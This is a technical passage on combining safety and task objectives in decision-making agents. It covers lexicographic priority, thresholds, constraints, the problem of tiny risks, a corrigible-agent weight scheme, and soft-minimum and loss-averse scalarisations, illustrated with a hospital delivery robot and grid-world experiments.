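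The alternatives differed in which types of flight, such as domestic, international and military, would use which airport. The six attributes were cost, safety, capacity, noise, social disruption and access time (Keeney, 1973, *A Decision Analysis with Multiple Objectives*). The analysts adapted each attribute to cover effects over time and estimated probabilities for its possible levels. They assessed the utility function with the Director of Airports. The multiplicative form required six constants from him, whereas the multilinear form would have required 62.

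They then built a second model of how the government should proceed, which added political effects, prestige and the flexibility to change plans later. Keeney says that the work strongly influenced the ministry's recommendations, though its influence on the final decision is unclear. Sandford Borins, who wrote his doctoral dissertation on airport planning in Toronto, reviewed the case after Raiffa's death. The ministry had wanted to close the existing airport and build a new one at Zumpango, 40 kilometres to the north. Raiffa recommended upgrading the old airport before making any irrevocable commitment. The government expropriated land at Zumpango in 1974, but local opposition stopped the project, and a later government revoked the expropriation in 2001. By the time Borins wrote, the old airport could handle nearly 40 million passengers a year.

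These events support Raiffa's advice more than they support multiplying scores. The advice depended on the value of keeping options open, which the second model included explicitly but the original six attributes did not. A weighted sum of the same six scores might have ranked the strategies in the same order. The study does show that a senior official could answer the questions needed to build a six-attribute utility function for a real decision. One of the six attributes was safety, and because the multiplicative form allows compensation, a large enough cost saving could make up for some loss of safety.

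## Lexicographic priority, thresholds and constraints

Under a weighted sum or one of Keeney's products, a large enough gain on the task makes up for at least some loss of safety. A lexicographic order that ranks safety first rules this out, because the task score only decides between equally safe options. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics put human safety first in this way, and researchers have proposed similar rankings for self-driving vehicles.

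### Why no single number reproduces the order

When safety and task can each take any value from 0 to 1, no aggregation function gives the lexicographic ranking. The economist Gérard Debreu made this point in 1954. Suppose some function f did give the ranking. For any safety score s, the option (s, 1) ranks above (s, 0), so f(s, 1) is greater than f(s, 0), and we can pick a fraction between them. If s′ is higher than s, then (s′, 0) ranks above (s, 1), so the fraction for s′ is greater than the fraction for s. Every safety score therefore has its own fraction. Since all fractions can be listed in a sequence, all the safety scores could be too. That is impossible for the numbers from 0 to 1, so f cannot exist.

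Shakerinava and colleagues note that a square and a line contain equally many points, but no mapping from the square to the line preserves the square's lexicographic order.

The proof works only if safety varies continuously. If the robot rounds its safety scores to hundredths, the function 101s + t reproduces the order exactly, because one step of safety adds 1.01 and the task score t can add at most 1. Rounding to millionths would require a multiplier above a million. A computer stores only finitely many numbers, so some such function always exists for a real robot, but the multiplier may be very large.

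### Expected utility as a ranked list

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem relies on continuity to produce a single utility function. In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that, without continuity, an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if we can give every outcome a list of utilities (u₁, …, u_d) such that the agent always prefers the lottery whose list of expected utilities is lexicographically higher. When the list has one entry, this is ordinary expected utility.

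The agent's preferences determine these lists less tightly than they determine a single utility. We can change the unit and zero of each entry, and add any multiple of a higher-ranked entry to a lower-ranked one, without changing the preferences. For example, we can replace the task utility with the task utility plus five times the safety utility. The task matters only between options with equal expected safety, and the change adds the same amount to each of those. A designer who uses such a list doesn't have to specify how many task points a safety point is worth.

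Ranked lists also avoid a problem with infinite penalties, which make every nonzero probability of the penalised outcome equally bad. *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Martin Smith, 2025) gives the example of a doctor with three drugs that all cure a fatal disease but may kill the patient, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. If death has an infinite penalty, all three drugs have the same expected utility, so the theory permits any of them. If death instead has the utility list (−1, 0), the drugs have expected utilities of (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and (−0.00000001, 0), and the doctor must choose the third.

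Hausner's theorem does not specify how many entries the list has or what they measure. Shakerinava and colleagues answer both questions for the case of a single outcome so bad that no chance of it is acceptable. Under their Safety First axiom, any lottery with some chance of that outcome is worse than every lottery with no chance of it. This violates continuity. If A and B are safe options and A is better, a gamble between A and the unsafe outcome is worse than B whenever the probability of A is below 1 and better than B when it is exactly 1, so no probability makes the gamble exactly as good as B.

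If the other axioms hold, and continuity still holds among safe lotteries, two utilities are enough:

- a safe outcome o has the utilities (0, u(o))
- the unsafe outcome has the utilities (−1, 0)

The expected value of the first entry is minus the probability of the unsafe outcome. The second entry matters only when two lotteries have the same probability of that outcome, in which case the lottery with the higher expected utility given safety ranks higher. Suppose the unsafe outcome is a collision and the robot has three routes. Route A has a 1 per cent chance of a collision and a task utility of 0.9 if there is none, which gives (−0.01, 0.891). Route B has a 2 per cent chance and a task utility of 1.0, which gives (−0.02, 0.98). Route C has a 1 per cent chance and a task utility of 0.5, which gives (−0.01, 0.495). The robot ranks A first, then C, then B.

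For an agent that acts repeatedly, Shakerinava and colleagues add a memorylessness axiom, under which past events do not affect preferences about the future. The second utility then follows a simple rule. If the robot earns a reward r now, its second utility is

P × r + γ × (the second utility of the rest of the run)

where P is the probability that the rest of the run is safe and γ is the discount factor. A delivery therefore counts for nothing in a run that later ends in a collision. Nor does anything after the collision count, so the robot has no reason to avoid hitting a second person.

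The axiom also doesn't allow for degrees of harm. Suppose the designers choose a bruise as the unsafe outcome. If death counted as safe, the axiom would make a tiny chance of a bruise worse than certain death, so death must also count as unsafe, and as exactly as bad as a bruise. If they choose death instead, a bruise counts as safe, and the robot may bruise people in order to be on time. A longer priority list of the kind Hausner's theorem allows, with deaths first, injuries second and the task third, avoids both results.

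### Best policies under priority and under constraints

Constraints are the most common alternative to strict priority. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises the expected return on one objective while keeping the expected returns on others within set limits. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that under strict priority, as with a single reward, one deterministic policy is best from every starting state. Under constraints, the best policy may need to randomise its actions and may depend on the starting state.

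The corridor example shows why a constrained agent may need to randomise. Suppose the hospital requires an average safety score of at least 0.6. Moderate meets this limit with a task score of 0.6, but the random mixture of Fast and Wait from the discussion of weighted sums also meets it, with an average task score of 0.614. Under this constraint, the mixture is therefore preferred, and the robot usually drives at full speed. The best policy can also depend on where runs start. If the limit applies to the average over all runs, how carefully the robot should drive in a crowded ward depends on how many other runs start in an empty one.

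Shakerinava and colleagues trace the difference to the independence axiom, which priority satisfies and constraints violate. Suppose the hospital allows a collision risk of at most 1 in 1,000 per planned run. A fast plan has a risk of 1.5 in 1,000, so the robot must use a slower one. If a coin toss then decides whether the run takes place, the fast plan's overall risk falls to 0.75 in 1,000, and the robot may use it. Both plans have the same chance of cancellation, so under independence the toss should not change how they rank.

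Their proof assumes that the agent discounts every utility in the list. The Safety First model does not discount the probability of a catastrophe, so the theorem does not directly cover it, although the theorem is interesting mainly because of this model. If a run has a fixed number of steps, the result is easy to extend to this model, because the agent can plan backwards from the last step, provided that its policy may depend on how many steps remain.

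### When a large weight gives the same choice

A weighted sum chooses Wait in the corridor whenever the safety weight is more than 9/7 (about 1.29) times the task weight. Wait scores 0.7 higher than Fast on safety and 0.9 lower on the task, so it beats Fast when the ratio of safety weight to task weight exceeds 0.9/0.7. It beats Moderate at a slightly lower ratio, above 0.5/0.4, or 1.25.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VSPO*, use the general form of this calculation to analyse the training of language models that should give accurate answers and also show some chosen behaviour, such as brevity. Let s\* and t\* be the safety and task scores of the option that comes first under strict priority. With finitely many options, a weight of λ on safety and 1 on the task selects the same option if

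λ > (tᵢ − t\*) / (s\* − sᵢ)

for every option i that is less safe. In words, the weight must exceed the largest amount of task that any rival offers per unit of safety given up.

This guarantees only that the two methods agree on the first choice. At λ = 1.3 the totals are 1.40 for Wait, 1.39 for Fast and 1.38 for Moderate. If a fire alarm then forces the robot to clear the corridor, Wait is no longer possible and the sum selects Fast, whereas strict priority would select Moderate. The two rankings agree in full only when λ is above 4/3. A new option can also break the agreement. If the robot learns to creep past people, with scores of (0.99, 0.6), λ must exceed 50 for the sum to still select Wait, although many hospitals would presumably prefer the robot to creep past.

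With a continuous range of options, there may be no weight that is large enough. Suppose the robot can choose any safety score s from 0 to 1, and its task score is then √(1 − s). Strict priority selects s = 1. The sum λs + √(1 − s) is highest where its slope is zero, which for λ above one half gives

s = 1 − 1/(4λ²)

| Weight λ | Safety score chosen | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
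| 10 | 0.9975 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.999975 | 0.005 |
| Strict priority | 1 | 0 |

The sum always stops short of full safety because, near s = 1, giving up a little safety raises the task score disproportionately. If the task score were 1 − s instead, each unit of safety given up would add one unit of task score, and any weight above 1 on safety would select s = 1. An exact imitation of lexicographic priority therefore requires a limit on how much task score the robot can gain per unit of safety given up near the safest option. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that no single reward reproduces the full lexicographic ranking of policies except in degenerate cases.

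A near miss of 0.000025 in the safety score might not matter, but a more practical drawback of large weights is that they magnify errors. At λ = 100, an error of 0.01 in the safety score counts as much as the entire range of the task score. Strict priority is even more sensitive to errors, since an error of any size can decide the choice.

### Thresholds, slack and hard limits

Designers who find strict priority too severe can soften it. With a threshold, any safety score above a set level counts the same as the level itself. If the threshold is 0.6, we replace each safety score s with the smaller of s and 0.6 before comparing options. Moderate and Wait then tie on safety, and the robot picks Moderate for its higher task score. With slack, the robot keeps every option whose safety score is within a set distance of the best available, then picks the one with the highest task score. Shakerinava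 and colleagues cite a 2015 planning algorithm by Wray and others that gives each objective some slack in this way. A hard limit discards every option with a safety score below 0.6.

All three select Moderate in the original corridor, but they make different choices when the options change. In the table, Squeeze is a slow pass through a dense crowd, with scores of (0.5, 0.2).

| Available options | Strict priority | Threshold 0.6 | Slack 0.4 | Hard limit 0.6 |
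|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, Moderate, Wait | Wait | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Fast, Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Fast | Moderate |
| Fast, Squeeze | Squeeze | Squeeze | Fast | None |

Slack works badly here because the options it allows depend on the safest one available. Once the robot cannot wait, the highest safety score is 0.6, so slack of 0.4 allows anything above 0.2, and the robot drives at full speed. It drives more dangerously because it lost an option it would not have chosen. In the crowd, where every option is dangerous, slack again allows the most dangerous one. The hard limit leaves the robot with no permitted option there, so the designers must add a fallback. A threshold doesn't need one added, because below 0.6 the robot always chooses the safer option.

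Applying slack to pairs of options instead, so that safety differences of up to 0.4 count as ties, produces a cycle. Fast beats Moderate because their safety scores tie and Fast has the better task score. Moderate beats Wait for the same reason. But Wait beats Fast because their safety scores differ by 0.7, which is too much to count as a tie.

Thresholds also need a small fix. With the level at 0.6, the scores (0.6, 0.6) and (1.0, 0.6) tie, although the second option dominates the first. Using the full safety score as a final tie-breaker solves this, but the jump at the threshold remains. If a sensor error lowers Moderate's safety score from 0.600 to 0.599, the robot stops and waits. The hospital has in effect decided that the step from 0.59 to 0.60 is worth any amount of delay and the step from 0.60 to 0.61 is worth none, which is an odd way to value distance from a patient.

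Shakerinava and colleagues compare priority with a penalty and a constraint in a path-planning problem. An agent must reach a target on the far side of an unsafe region. Its cost is the length of the path, and its risk is the part of the path inside the region. Under priority, the agent goes all the way around the region. With the penalty in their example, or with a constraint that allows some risk, it takes a shortcut through the region. A constraint of zero risk leads to the same path as priority, but only because a risk-free path exists. If there is no such path, the constraint has no solution, but priority still selects the path with the least risk.

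### The objection from tiny risks

A robot near people rarely has a riskless path, and this leads to the main objection to strict priority. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised it in 2006 against moral theories with absolute prohibitions. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extended it to every theory that ranks one kind of reason strictly above another. For the delivery robot, the argument runs as follows:

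1. No gain on the task makes up for a collision.
2. If so, no gain on the task makes up for a chance of a collision, however small.
3. Every movement near people carries some chance of a collision, and two movements hardly ever carry exactly the same chance.
4. Therefore safety decides every choice, and the task never counts.

The robot would still move when moving is the safest option, since someone can trip over a parked robot and late medicine can harm a patient. But it would take a ten-minute detour to cut the risk of a collision from two in a billion to one in a billion. No robot can estimate risks that finely, so errors in its risk model would determine most of its routes.

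Anyone who accepts the first premise and wants a useful robot has reason to question the second. Huemer considers two alternatives to it. Under maximal risk tolerance, priority applies only when the harm is certain, and a large enough benefit can justify any smaller chance of harm. A robot is never certain that it will hit someone, so its first objective would never have priority. Under a risk threshold, priority applies only when the probability of harm exceeds some level t.

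The threshold sounds like ordinary good sense, but small risks add up. Suppose the limit is 1 in 100,000 per movement and each movement carries a risk of one in a million, independently of the others. Every movement is well within the limit. Over 10,000 movements, the chance of at least one collision is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00995

or about 1 per cent, which is roughly a thousand times the limit. A robot that makes five decisions a second gets there in about 33 minutes.

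Huemer objects that a threshold rule is inconsistent because it permits each movement separately but forbids all of them together. If doing A is acceptable whether or not one does B, and doing B is acceptable whether or not one does A, then doing both should be acceptable.

One reply is to apply the limit to the whole sequence, but Huemer argues that this would forbid practically any system of criminal justice. Suppose it is absolutely wrong to run more than a risk t of punishing an innocent person, and a court convicts only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of t. Over millions of trials, the court system will still almost certainly exceed the limit. If each juror counts only the risks they have personally taken, the standard of proof depends on who is on the jury. One jury might need 95 per cent certainty, and another 99 per cent because its members had previously convicted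 someone whose guilt was doubtful.

The reply works better for a hospital than for a court, since a hospital can set a yearly risk budget for its whole fleet and slow every robot down when it buys another. But a robot that makes five decisions a second for eight hours a day makes about 50 million movements a year, so a yearly collision risk of 1 per cent allows an average risk of only about one in 5 billion per movement. A threshold that low is almost the same as tolerating no risk, unless most movements take place far from anybody.

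Another reply is to limit the risk to each person instead of the total. Ten thousand movements past 10,000 different people would be acceptable, because nobody faces more than one chance in a million. Huemer objects that such a rule can favour far greater harm. With a limit of one in a million per person, the rule forbids a route that exposes a single patient to a risk of 1.1 in a million. It permits a route that exposes each of a thousand people to a risk of 0.9 in a million, although that route is about 800 times as likely to injure someone. The limit also fails to protect people whom the robot meets constantly, since a nurse whom it passes 10,000 times faces the full 1 per cent risk.

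Huemer also discusses the doctrine of double effect, which limits the absolute ban to intended harm. This would be of little use for a delivery robot, because its collisions are accidents and the ban would not cover the harm its designers want to prevent.

### Answers from defenders of priority

Chad Lee-Stronach argues in *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) that theories with strict priorities can guide risky choices after all. As Smith explains, the proposal combines ranked lists of utilities with a threshold for negligible risk. The decision-maker leaves any outcome below the threshold out of the model. The threshold may vary with the stakes and the time available to decide. Lee-Stronach's later *Morality, Uncertainty* distinguishes types of constraint-based theory that critics had treated as one and proves possibility and impossibility results about them.

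Smith keeps unlikely outcomes in the model and discounts them only when choosing. For each action, the agent sets aside the outcomes below the threshold, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and compares the resulting lists of expected utilities. Suppose a drive to the pharmacy for a friend's headache has a 0.00000001 probability of killing someone, and the threshold is twice that. Without the threshold, the drive has the utilities (−0.00000001, 0) and leaving the friend in pain has (0, −1), so priority forbids the trip. With the threshold, the drive has (0, 0) and is preferred. Because the accident stays in the model, the agent can take it into account again if news of an icy road raises the accident's probability above the threshold.

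Smith also identifies a serious problem, which is that the result depends on how finely we describe outcomes. Suppose an agent hands someone a random pill from a pile of 100 million, ten of which are poisoned, and the threshold is 2 in 100 million. The chance that the pill is poisoned is 10 in 100 million, which is too high to ignore. But if each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a chance of 1 in 100 million, and the agent may ignore all ten. In the same way, a more detailed simulator would make a robot less careful. A collision risk of 5 in a million exceeds a threshold of one in a million, but if the simulator treats collisions in each second of the pass as separate outcomes, all of them may fall below it.

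To solve this problem, Smith defines negligible risks by how abnormal an outcome would be rather than how improbable it is. On this definition, ten equally abnormal outcomes are together just as abnormal as one, so splitting an outcome cannot make it negligible. This removes the ambiguity but gives engineers a harder task. They can estimate how often people step out of doorways in front of a robot, but it is much less clear whether doing so would be abnormal, and an abnormal event may still happen often enough to injure people. Smith aims to extend decision theory and does not argue in the paper that anything actually has strict priority.

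Ordinary expected utility makes it possible to accept the first premise and reject the second without a threshold. Suppose the task score lies between 0 and 1 and a collision subtracts 1,000,000. No gain on the task makes up for a certain collision, but a full point makes up for a collision risk below one in a million, because the expected loss is then less than one point. The upper limit of 1 must apply to the total score for everything the robot will ever do, or enough deliveries would again make up for a collision. Each delivery must therefore be worth less than the last, so a robot that had already made many deliveries would accept hardly any risk to bring a patient urgent medicine.

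Huemer concludes that we should give up strict priority. If a harm that is certain to occur has a large finite weight W, a probability p of that harm has the weight p × W. W can be large enough that only extreme circumstances outweigh the harm. This makes the trade-off explicit. A hospital that lets its robot take at most a one-in-a-million risk of a collision to save ten seconds values avoiding a collision at 10 million seconds of delivery time, or about 116 days. People may find the figure distasteful, but they can argue about it. A negligible-risk threshold of one in a million is harder to defend in these terms, because it lets the robot take a risk of 0.9 in a million to save one second but forbids a risk of 1.1 in a million however much the patient needs the medicine.

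The third premise can also be challenged, because designers choose what the first objective measures. Exact ties are rare if it measures the probability of a collision, but common if it measures compliance with a rule, such as staying below walking pace whenever the sensors detect someone within a metre. Many movements comply fully with such a rule, so the robot can choose among them by how well they serve the task. Shakerinava and colleagues suggest a use of this type, in which the first objective keeps an AI system inside a restricted environment. They also concede that objectives that permit no trade-off may be uncommon in practice. A hospital that adopts such a rule still trades safety against speed when it sets the distance and the speed limit.

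### Weight gaps in a recent agent design

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, applies priority to corrigibility, which means that an AI system stays open to correction and shutdown by people. The proposed agent has five objectives, in this order: waiting for human approval, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, but it is a weighted sum

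U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

in which the weights decrease and the gaps between them meet three conditions:

- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₄ > (2B/c)α₅

Here B is the largest absolute value the task utility can take, and c is the size of the smallest penalty for an irreversible effect. Since the task utility lies between −B and B, improving it can add at most 2Bα₅ to the total, while an irreversible effect subtracts at least cα₄. The last condition makes cα₄ larger than 2Bα₅, so no success on the task can outweigh even the smallest irreversible effect.

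This works because the penalties come in jumps. The approval and truth scores are +1 or −1, and the penalty for irreversible effects is either zero or at least c. With B = 1 and c = 0.1, α₄ must be more than 20 times α₅. With c = 0.001, it must be more than 2,000 times as large. If penalties can be arbitrarily small, no finite weight is enough, just as on the curve √(1 − s). This last case is the one that matters for the hospital robot, because distances and speeds near people vary continuously. Nayebi lists continuous robot control and setting the gaps automatically among the open problems.

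In a game with a single round, Nayebi proves that an agent with these weights always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and has no irreversible effects, and pursues the task only within those limits. If the agent has learned its scores imperfectly, the guarantee becomes a probability. The chance of a failure is at most

ε × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

where ε combines the errors in the agent's scores and in its planning, and the Δs are the margins by which the weights satisfy the three conditions, up to a constant factor. For example, take B = 1, c = 0.1 and weights of 80, 60, 41, 40 and 1. The margins are then 36, 40 and 2, so an error of 0.1 allows a failure probability of up to about 5.5 per cent. Nearly all of this comes from the last margin, between irreversible effects and the task. Multiplying every weight by ten would not help, because it would multiply the errors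 in the total as well.

For agents that act repeatedly, the theorem has a further condition that is much harder to meet. Each margin must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. The third margin is always smaller than α₄, and M is always larger than 4α₄ because the first three weights are all larger than the fourth. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, so γ must be below 1/9. Such an agent values a reward one step ahead at less than a ninth of the same reward now, whereas planning agents commonly use discount factors of 0.9 or more. Wider gaps do not help, because M grows with them.

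The order of the objectives also has a drawback. Waiting for approval ranks first and is always possible, so the agent never acts without asking. This may be acceptable for an assistant that sends a few emails a day, but a robot that adjusts its course five times a second would need five approvals a second unless a person could approve a whole delivery in advance. Even then, somebody must still decide how the robot should trade safety against speed along the way.

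## Maximin and loss-averse sums

Maximin chooses the option whose lowest score is highest, which in the corridor is Moderate. It therefore protects whichever objective is doing worst, whereas strict priority protects the objective that the designers ranked first, even when that objective is already doing well.

Maximin ranks options by their lowest score, so improving any other score has no effect. A refinement called leximin gives the other scores some effect by breaking ties with the next-lowest score. But leximin still ranks (0.60, 0.60) above (0.59, 1.00), so a gain of 0.01 on one objective outweighs a loss of 0.40 on the other.

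### The soft minimum

The soft minimum gives extra importance to low scores but some credit for every improvement:

S = −(1/β) ln(e^(−βx₁) + … + e^(−βxₙ))

The positive number β controls how much the lowest score dominates. When β is large, e^(−βx) shrinks quickly as x rises, so nearly all of the sum in brackets comes from the lowest score, and the logarithm converts the sum back to roughly that score. When β is close to zero, the exponentials are nearly linear, so the ranking is that of the plain sum. The table averages the exponentials instead of adding them, which raises all three values by the same amount and does not change the ranking.

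| β | Fast | Moderate | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 (average) | 0.65 (highest) | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 (highest) | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.60 (highest) | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.60 (highest) | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.60 (highest) | 0.13 |
| No limit (maximin) | 0.30 | 0.60 (highest) | 0.10 |

The choice switches from Fast to Moderate at a β of about 0.83. Wait never wins, because the function treats safety and task alike.

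A small gain in safety raises the soft minimum e^(β(t − s)) times as much as an equal gain on the task, where s and t are the current safety and task scores. For Fast, t − s is 0.7, so this ratio is about 2 at β = 1, 33 at β = 5 and over a million at β = 20. Under the soft minimum, no task score, however high, can make up for a safety score more than (ln 2)/β below Moderate's. At β = 5 this margin is 0.14, so any option with a safety score below 0.46 ranks below Moderate.

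The soft minimum ranks options exactly as the sum of −e^(−βxᵢ) does, because taking the logarithm does not change the ranking. It is therefore separable, unlike maximin, and it accepts negative scores, which most of the power family does not.

### Sums that punish losses

The exponential is one of many curves that a designer can apply to each score before adding. Any increasing curve that flattens as the score rises makes a loss count for more than an equal gain. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, proposed four such schemes for learning agents. In each, a score of zero is neutral:

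- SFELLA (split-function exp-log loss aversion): ln(x + 1) for gains, 1 − e^(−x) for losses
- ELA (exponential loss aversion): 1 − e^(−x) throughout
- LELA (linear-exponential loss aversion): 1 − e^(−x) + x
- SEBA (squared error based alignment): x for performance objectives, −x² for alignment objectives, which can never rise above zero

ELA ranks options in the same order as the soft minimum with β = 1, and differs only by a constant from a function Rolf proposed in 2020. The table shows how large a gain on one objective is needed to offset a loss on another when both start at zero. For SEBA, the loss is on an alignment objective and the gain is on a performance objective.

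| Loss | Plain sum | SEBA | LELA | SFELLA | ELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 4.6 | No gain is enough |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 7.4 | 594 | No gain is enough |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 21 | 194 million | No gain is enough |

SEBA penalizes losses smaller than 1 less than the plain sum does, because squaring shrinks them. SFELLA's weakness is that its result depends on where zero lies. The original corridor scores contain no losses, and SFELLA gives Fast the highest score. If the designers treat 0.5 as neutral and subtract it from every score, Fast's safety score becomes a loss and Moderate comes out ahead, but only by 0.19 to 0.18.

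### The bottle, door and box experiments

Smith and colleagues tested the functions in four small grid worlds, where each agent had a performance objective and an alignment objective. In BreakableBottles, the agent must deliver two bottles, but it may drop and break one if it carries both at once. In UnbreakableBottles, it can pick up the dropped bottle. In Doors, the agent can reach its goal in 6 moves by leaving doors open, in 8 by closing them behind it, or in 10 by going around. In Sokoban, a box blocks the way, and the quickest push traps the box in a corner permanently.

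The baseline was thresholded priority with alignment first, which had done best in earlier tests on the same worlds. Each agent learned for 5,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated every run 100 times. They judged behaviour by a combined score in which one unit of alignment is worth 10 to 50 units of performance, depending on the world. The table gives the average score during learning. For the last column, they multiplied the alignment rewards by 100.

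| World | SFELLA | Thresholded priority | SEBA | Plain sum | Plain sum, alignment × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.43 | 1.48 | 6.05 |
| Doors | 4.38 | 3.87 | −0.48 | −0.47 | 3.95 |
| Sokoban | −10.29 | 10.76 | −14.98 | −14.97 | 10.86 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 27.99 | 27.09 | 28.71 | 28.76 | 27.42 |

SFELLA beat thresholded priority in three worlds but did much worse in Sokoban. After training, the best of the new functions and the baseline differed very little, so the advantage was making fewer mistakes while learning, which would matter for a robot that learns among people. In BreakableBottles, the thresholded agent was slow to learn to deliver while it was still learning the alignment objective, whereas the SFELLA agent improved on both from the start.

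The last column weakens the case for the curve. With alignment multiplied by 100, the plain sum scores within 0.6 of SFELLA in three worlds and beats it by 21 points in Sokoban. The comparison slightly favors the sum, because the evaluation score is also a weighted combination.

SFELLA's advantage is that it tolerates a badly chosen performance scale. When the performance rewards in BreakableBottles were multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 100, SFELLA's score stayed between 5.5 and 6.6, while the plain sum's fell from 6.0 to 1.4. SFELLA was less tolerant of changes to the alignment scale. Multiplying the alignment rewards by 100 lowered its score to −3.49 in BreakableBottles, and multiplying them by 10 raised it to 10.92 in Sokoban, slightly above the baseline.

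Smith and colleagues suspected that SFELLA learned faster because it has no jumps, so they rounded the agent's values before applying the curve. Rounding alignment values to whole numbers cut SFELLA's score in BreakableBottles to 4.08, and rounding to the nearest hundred cut it to 1.39. They take this as support for smooth functions. But rounding to the nearest hundred also erases every alignment loss below 50, so the agent may have done worse only because its rounded values no longer included those losses.

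In a later experiment by the same team, agents had to keep up supplies of food and drink, each of which ran down while they collected the other. The plain-sum agent settled on one of the two, while agents with exponential or SFELLA curves alternated between them. The researchers then added gold and raised its reward sixteenfold. The SFELLA agent spent 258 of its last 5,000 steps on gold and the exponential agent only 40, because large gains add almost no utility on an exponential curve.

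Heavy penalties for losses can also stop an agent from acting at all. If every action causes a loss on some objective, doing nothing may score best. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agent should ask a person when the loss-averse function rules out the plan that scores highest under the plain sum and leaves no other usable plan.

### Curving the rewards or the long-run values

A learning agent receives a reward at each step and uses these rewards to learn a value for each action, which estimates the rewards still to come. A designer can apply the curve to the rewards or to the learned values. In the results above, Smith and colleagues applied it to the learned values when the agent chose an action. When they applied it to the rewards instead, SFELLA lost its advantage in BreakableBottles and did much worse than thresholded priority in Doors.

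They write that, with enough experience of the same action, both methods approach the same values and differ only in how fast the agent learns. This holds if an action leads to a single fixed reward, but not in general, because transforming a sum generally gives a different result from transforming each reward and then adding. Suppose a robot can cause one safety loss of 3 or three losses of 1. Without discounting, both have a long-run value of −3, which SFELLA turns into −19.1. If SFELLA is applied to each reward instead, the single loss still counts as −19.1, but the three smaller losses add up to only −5.2.

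The choice between curving the rewards and curving the long-run value also changes how the robot weighs success against harm. If each delivery is worth 1, curving the rewards gives every delivery a credit of 0.69, so 28 deliveries make up for the loss of 3. Curving the long-run value makes each further delivery worth less than the one before, so the robot would need 194 million deliveries to make up for the same loss.

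Yet curved rewards make the robot more careful about rare accidents, so neither method is always the more cautious one. A 10 per cent chance of losing 3 has a long-run value of −0.3, which SFELLA turns into −0.35. Applying SFELLA to the reward before averaging gives a tenth of −19.1, or −1.9.

There is a third possibility, which is to curve the total over a whole run. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, show how to do this with a reward at every step:

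new reward = f(total so far + reward) − f(total so far)

These rewards add up exactly to f of the final total. Under SFELLA, three successive losses of 1 give rewards of −1.7, −4.7 and −12.7, so the third loss counts over seven times as much as the first. The agent must keep track of its total so far, which is unnecessary with a plain sum, and two robots in the same spot may need to act differently because of what each has already done. As Kim and colleagues point out, spreading the reward over the steps also gives a learning algorithm more feedback than a single reward at the end of the run.

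### Smooth Chebyshev scalarisation

Much of the recent work uses a weighted relative of the soft minimum, which is a smooth version of the Chebyshev rule (many papers spell it Tchebycheff). The hard rule looks only at the largest weighted shortfall, whereas the smooth version maximises

−μ ln(e^(w₁(z₁ − x₁)/μ) + … + e^(wₙ(zₙ − xₙ)/μ))

where zᵢ is the reference level for objective i and μ is the amount of smoothing. If all objectives share the same weight w and the same reference level, this ranks options as the soft minimum does with β = w/μ. With both weights at 0.5, the corridor robot switches from Fast to Moderate as μ falls below about 0.6.

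Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, applied it to a ground robot that had to find scattered objects, cover the area and limit its own exposure. They compared methods by hypervolume over eight sets of weights. The hard Chebyshev rule reached 0.122 and the weighted sum 0.199. With fixed smoothing, hypervolume rose steadily from 0.125 at μ = 0.01 to 0.200 at μ = 10, where the function is almost a weighted sum, so more curvature made learning worse. They attribute this to the network losing what it had learned about the other objectives when, with little smoothing, nearly all of the learning signal comes from the worst-performing one.

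Murillo-González and colleagues' own method changes μ during training, raising it when the objectives pull the policy in opposite directions. It reached a hypervolume of 0.291, which they credit to the adaptation. Their further tests suggest the cause was another step, which removes the conflicting part of each objective's update before adding the updates together. Without that step the hypervolume fell to 0.187, but with it and a fixed μ of 5 it was 0.290. Adapting μ therefore added almost nothing to the average, although the fixed setting did very badly for some sets of weights.

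Jiang and colleagues found that smooth Chebyshev scalarisation was the most robust of the functions they tried on the GraphAllocBench problems where a weighted sum misses good compromises. It requires a reference point, which a learning agent does not know in advance, so they used an estimate that they updated during training. In language-model training, *Projection Optimization* (2025) combines several rewards with a weighted p-norm, which is closely related to the power mean. As with the power mean, p = 1 gives the plain sum.

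A curve does not guarantee that any objective stays above a set level. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts safety into separate constraints and uses smooth Chebyshev scalarisation only for the remaining objectives. It measures each shortfall from the best value that any safe policy can reach. If the agent may randomise, varying the weights reaches every safe Pareto-optimal policy, and each set of positive weights fixes the average score on every objective. A weighted sum may not fix these scores, because it can tie options as different as Fast and Wait.

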